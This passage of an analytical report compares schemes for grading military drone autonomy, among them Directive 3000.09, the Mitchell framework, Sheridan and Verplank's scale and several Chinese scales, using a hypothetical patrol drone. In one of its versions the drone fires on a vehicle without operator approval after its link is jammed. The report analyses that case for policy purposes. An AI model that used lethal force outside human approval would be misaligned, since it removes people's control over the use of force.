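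Version B could also be at level 3. If its extra instruction is a fixed rule, such as "no link, matching vehicle, fire", then it is automation by the framework's definition, even if the result is lethal. It would reach level 4 only if the drone assessed the situation itself. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 depends on how the machine reaches a decision, not on whether a person approves it. The Mission category also combines sensors and weapons, so a drone that manages its cameras on its own but needs permission to shoot deserves two grades in that category.

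The framework's defenders can fairly reply that, in the teams it describes, the flight lead or mission commander must confirm and permit any use of weapons, whatever the drone's level. Version B breaks that rule, so it falls outside the concept and doesn't belong on the scale. Penney and colleagues also state that they don't intend the framework as a specification or a standard. They want it to help pilots tell engineers what they need.

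### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons separates the two versions most clearly, although it has no numbered levels. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that these definitions rest mainly on the operator's role rather than the weapon's sophistication.

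Version A is therefore semi-autonomous because the operator selects the vehicle, even though the drone searches, identifies and tracks by itself. Version B is autonomous. If the operator had selected the vehicle before the jamming began, the drone could have finished the attack alone and still been semi-autonomous, like a homing missile that needs no guidance after launch.

The class depends on the drone's design, not on how it behaves on a given flight. If the version B drone flies again the next evening, the link holds and an operator approves the shot, it behaves exactly like version A. But the Department of Defense requires a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes to go through the review for autonomous weapons, so grading the drone by that flight would give the wrong class.

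A "specific target group" has to be a particular set of objects, such as one formation of tanks, rather than a type of target. For example, an officer selects a specific group by authorising an attack on the three launchers now parked by the bridge, but not by authorising attacks on any launcher along the road. Chinese military writers often leave it unclear whether "humans decide" means approving each strike or approving a plan. Under the American definition, a weapon carrying out a plan that specified only a type of vehicle would be autonomous, even if a general had approved the plan.

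Classifying a weapon as autonomous changes who must approve it but does not prohibit it. Three senior officials must approve version B before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. Version A would go through the ordinary procedures if it has no mode for firing on its own. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 text, as saying that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

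The department requires that every such weapon allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. An officer who studied the road the day before and enabled the fire-alone instruction for one night might meet that requirement without ever seeing the vehicle.

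The original 2012 edition dealt with lost links more explicitly. It required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform, if it lost communications, must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 edition has no such clause, but it reaches a similar result by classing any weapon with a mode for selecting and engaging such targets as autonomous. It also requires a weapon to stop or seek operator input if it can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. Without a link, version B can't seek that input, so it can fire within those limits but must otherwise stop.

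The Department of Defense treats a weapon with a human on the loop as a type of autonomous weapon, while the Congressional Research Service contrasts "human-supervised" weapons with fully autonomous ones. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely mix up these categories. China's UN papers instead distinguish weapons by whether anyone can stop them, so a drone that attacks on its own but obeys a recall order is autonomous by the Pentagon's definition and probably acceptable to Beijing.

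The directive also excludes some weapons that kill without approval, such as mines, and it excludes unarmed platforms. *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, considers the second exclusion out of date. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. If an unarmed version of the patrol drone sent the vehicle's position to a missile battery, the most important decision might happen in software that is part of neither the drone nor the battery.

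The January 2023 edition of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy appears to be the latest public one, but its replacement is overdue. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the policy within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). That deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December there was no public sign of a new edition, though the department may have changed its policy without announcing it. Congress may learn of a change before the public does, because the defense secretary has to notify its defense committees within 30 days. Senator Ruben Gallego warned in June that a hurried revision could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire and civilian casualties.

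### The grades side by side

The table adds Sheridan and Verplank's ten steps, applied only to the decision to fire.

| Scheme | Version A | Version B | Does the grade change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL, 2005 chart | 4 | 4 | No |
| ALFUS index, invented scores | 6.15 | 6.23, or 6.57 with jamming | Slightly |
| Yan and Liu | III | III | No |
| Sheridan and Verplank | 5 | 7 to 10, depending on whether it reports afterwards | Yes |
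| Four authority levels (2011) | 3 | 4 | Probably |
| Mitchell, Core | 3 or 4 | The same | No |
| Mitchell, Mission | 1 to 3 | 3, or higher if the drone uses judgement | Perhaps |
| Directive 3000.09 | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous | Yes |

The two schemes that show the change most clearly, Sheridan and Verplank's and the Pentagon's, classify a drone by what the person does at the moment of attack. Neither measures how well the drone performs, so a drone that mistakenly fired at tractors would get the same grade as one that never made a mistake if the person's role were the same. An officer choosing between two drones would need to know both the person's role and how well each drone performs.

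### The advice to stop using levels

In its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, had already recommended that the department abandon levels of autonomy. The board still supported autonomy itself, and the Federation of American Scientists quotes the same report urging the department to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions".

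The board thought that levels draw attention to the computer and away from how it works with its operator. Levels also imply that machine intelligence comes in distinct grades, and that a vehicle can stay at one grade for a whole mission. The patrol drone shows why the second idea is misleading. It handles the detour without help, but a minute later, in version A, it can't act without an officer.

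The board wanted designers to state which decisions the person makes and which the computer makes, for each phase of the mission and each level of command. Described this way, versions A and B match on flying, replanning and recognising the vehicle, but differ on who approves the shot and who can still stop it. Such a description takes a page for each aircraft, while a level takes one digit. Levels have probably survived because a minister who wants to know whether one country is ahead of another won't read that much.

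The closest Chinese counterparts are a proposal by engineers at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute to grade each phase of combat, and the task models of Zou and colleagues. Neither group presents its idea as a way to record who approves an attack. The 2012 advice did not end the practice in America, where the Mitchell Institute published its five levels ten years later.

### Who decides at the top level

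In 2004 a study group of the NATO Industrial Advisory Group, which represents defence companies, sorted unmanned systems into four levels: remotely controlled, automated, autonomous without learning, and autonomous with the ability to change their own rules. Systems at the top level can learn, which China's UN papers list as a feature of unacceptable weapons. NATO's principles for military AI concern responsibility and do not define levels of autonomy. They require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site.

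The next table sets out what each scheme specifies about an attack at its highest level.

| Scheme | Top level | Who selects the target | Who approves the attack | Who can abort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and Liu | V, fully autonomous swarm | Not stated | People keep the final decision, but its scope is unclear | Not stated |
| Shen and colleagues | 6, group reason | The swarm chooses what to search for | Not stated | Not stated |
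| T/CICC 02007, Chinese group standard | Group intelligence | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| ACL, 2005 chart | 10, fully autonomous swarms | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| ALFUS | Highest reference point | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| NATO industrial group | 4, autonomous and learning | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sheridan and Verplank | 10 | The machine | Nobody | Not stated |
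| Four authority levels | 4, fully autonomous | Not stated | Nobody, for single tasks | A person, perhaps after a long delay |
| Penney and colleagues | 5, autonomous | Not stated | The flight lead or mission commander | The same person, through general control of the drone |
| Department of Defense directive | Autonomous weapon | The weapon | Nobody, once it is active | Operators, if the design lets them supervise |

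### Whether Chinese scales neglect human authority

Seven of the nine entries for the three Chinese schemes are "Not stated", as are all nine for the ACL, ALFUS and the NATO industrial group. The gaps in the Chinese schemes are therefore weak evidence for the charge that Chinese engineers neglect human authority. Yan and Liu, who worked from the American scales, went further than those scales by writing that people keep the final decision, although this does not affect their score.

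The Western schemes with fuller entries had other purposes. Sheridan and Verplank studied how people and computers share work, the 2011 roadmap and Directive 3000.09 are government documents, and the Mitchell framework is partly for pilots. It is unfair to compare Yan and Liu's engineering paper with the directive, which is a policy. It would be just as unfair to conclude that Americans don't care who can stop a drone by comparing the ACL with China's 2022 working paper for the UN, which requires that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time.

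Chinese engineers have also worked on authority outside of autonomy scales. Litan and colleagues, for example, developed rules for switching tasks between human and machine.

Part of the criticism is valid, however. Chinese engineers knew of a scale that included approval, because Wang and Liu described Sheridan's in 2012. Yan and Liu published eleven years after the first edition of Directive 3000.09 and could easily have added a column for who approves the shot. The same criticism applies to the engineers who built ALFUS, since Sheridan's scale was available to them too.

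The Pentagon's public directive sets out for its own officials which weapons need approval and who gives it. The PLA has no comparable public document, though it may have unpublished ones. China's UN papers describe rules for states in general and don't specify which official must approve a weapon. The Pentagon, however, has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop, so outsiders mostly can't check which ones have passed the review.

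### The same number on different scales

Equal numbers on two scales do not mean equal autonomy. Level 4, for example, has at least eight meanings:

| Scheme | Range | What level 4 means |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, 2005 chart | 1–10 | One aircraft replans its own route |
| Sheridan and Verplank | 1–10 | The machine recommends one option and a person decides |
| NASA's ladder | 0–5 | People do less than 5 per cent of the work |
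| Yan and Liu | I–V | Several aircraft cooperate, and a lead aircraft assigns tactical decisions |
| Shen and colleagues | 1–6 | A swarm tells friend from foe and makes small tactical plans |
| Four authority levels | 1–4 | The system turns human goals into tasks by itself |
| Mitchell Institute | 1–5 | The aircraft decides how to carry out a mission order |
| NATO's STANAG 4586 | 1–5 | A ground station controls the drone, except for launch and landing |

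The last of these, STANAG 4586, is a standard that lets one country's ground station work with another's drone. Its levels run the other way, with a higher level meaning that the station has more control. At level 5 the station also handles launch and landing, so a drone advertised as "level 5" under this standard would be one that an operator can control from start to finish.

Converting the grades to percentages doesn't make the scales comparable. Version A scores 40 per cent on the ACL chart (4 out of 10), 60 per cent on Yan and Liu's scale (3 out of 5) and 75 per cent on the four authority levels (3 out of 4). Version B scores 40, 60 and 100 per cent. No single factor converts one scale into another, because the shot that raises version B's grade on the authority levels makes no difference on the other two scales.

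The names of autonomy levels are as unreliable as their numbers for comparing classifications. "Semi-autonomous" is the second-highest of the Mitchell Institute's five levels, above "full automation", but in the Pentagon's directive it describes systems for which a person still selects every target. A drone at the Mitchell Institute's semi-autonomous level could therefore be fully autonomous under the directive.

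The website of Taiwan's defence ministry has a five-level autonomy scheme translated from the Mitchell framework. It is easy to mistake for a mainland Chinese scale because its top level is 全自主 (full autonomy), the term Yan and Liu also use for their top level. Where the American original contrasts automation with autonomy, the translation mistakenly uses 自動化 (automation) for both, so it defines automation twice, the second time with the meaning of autonomy.
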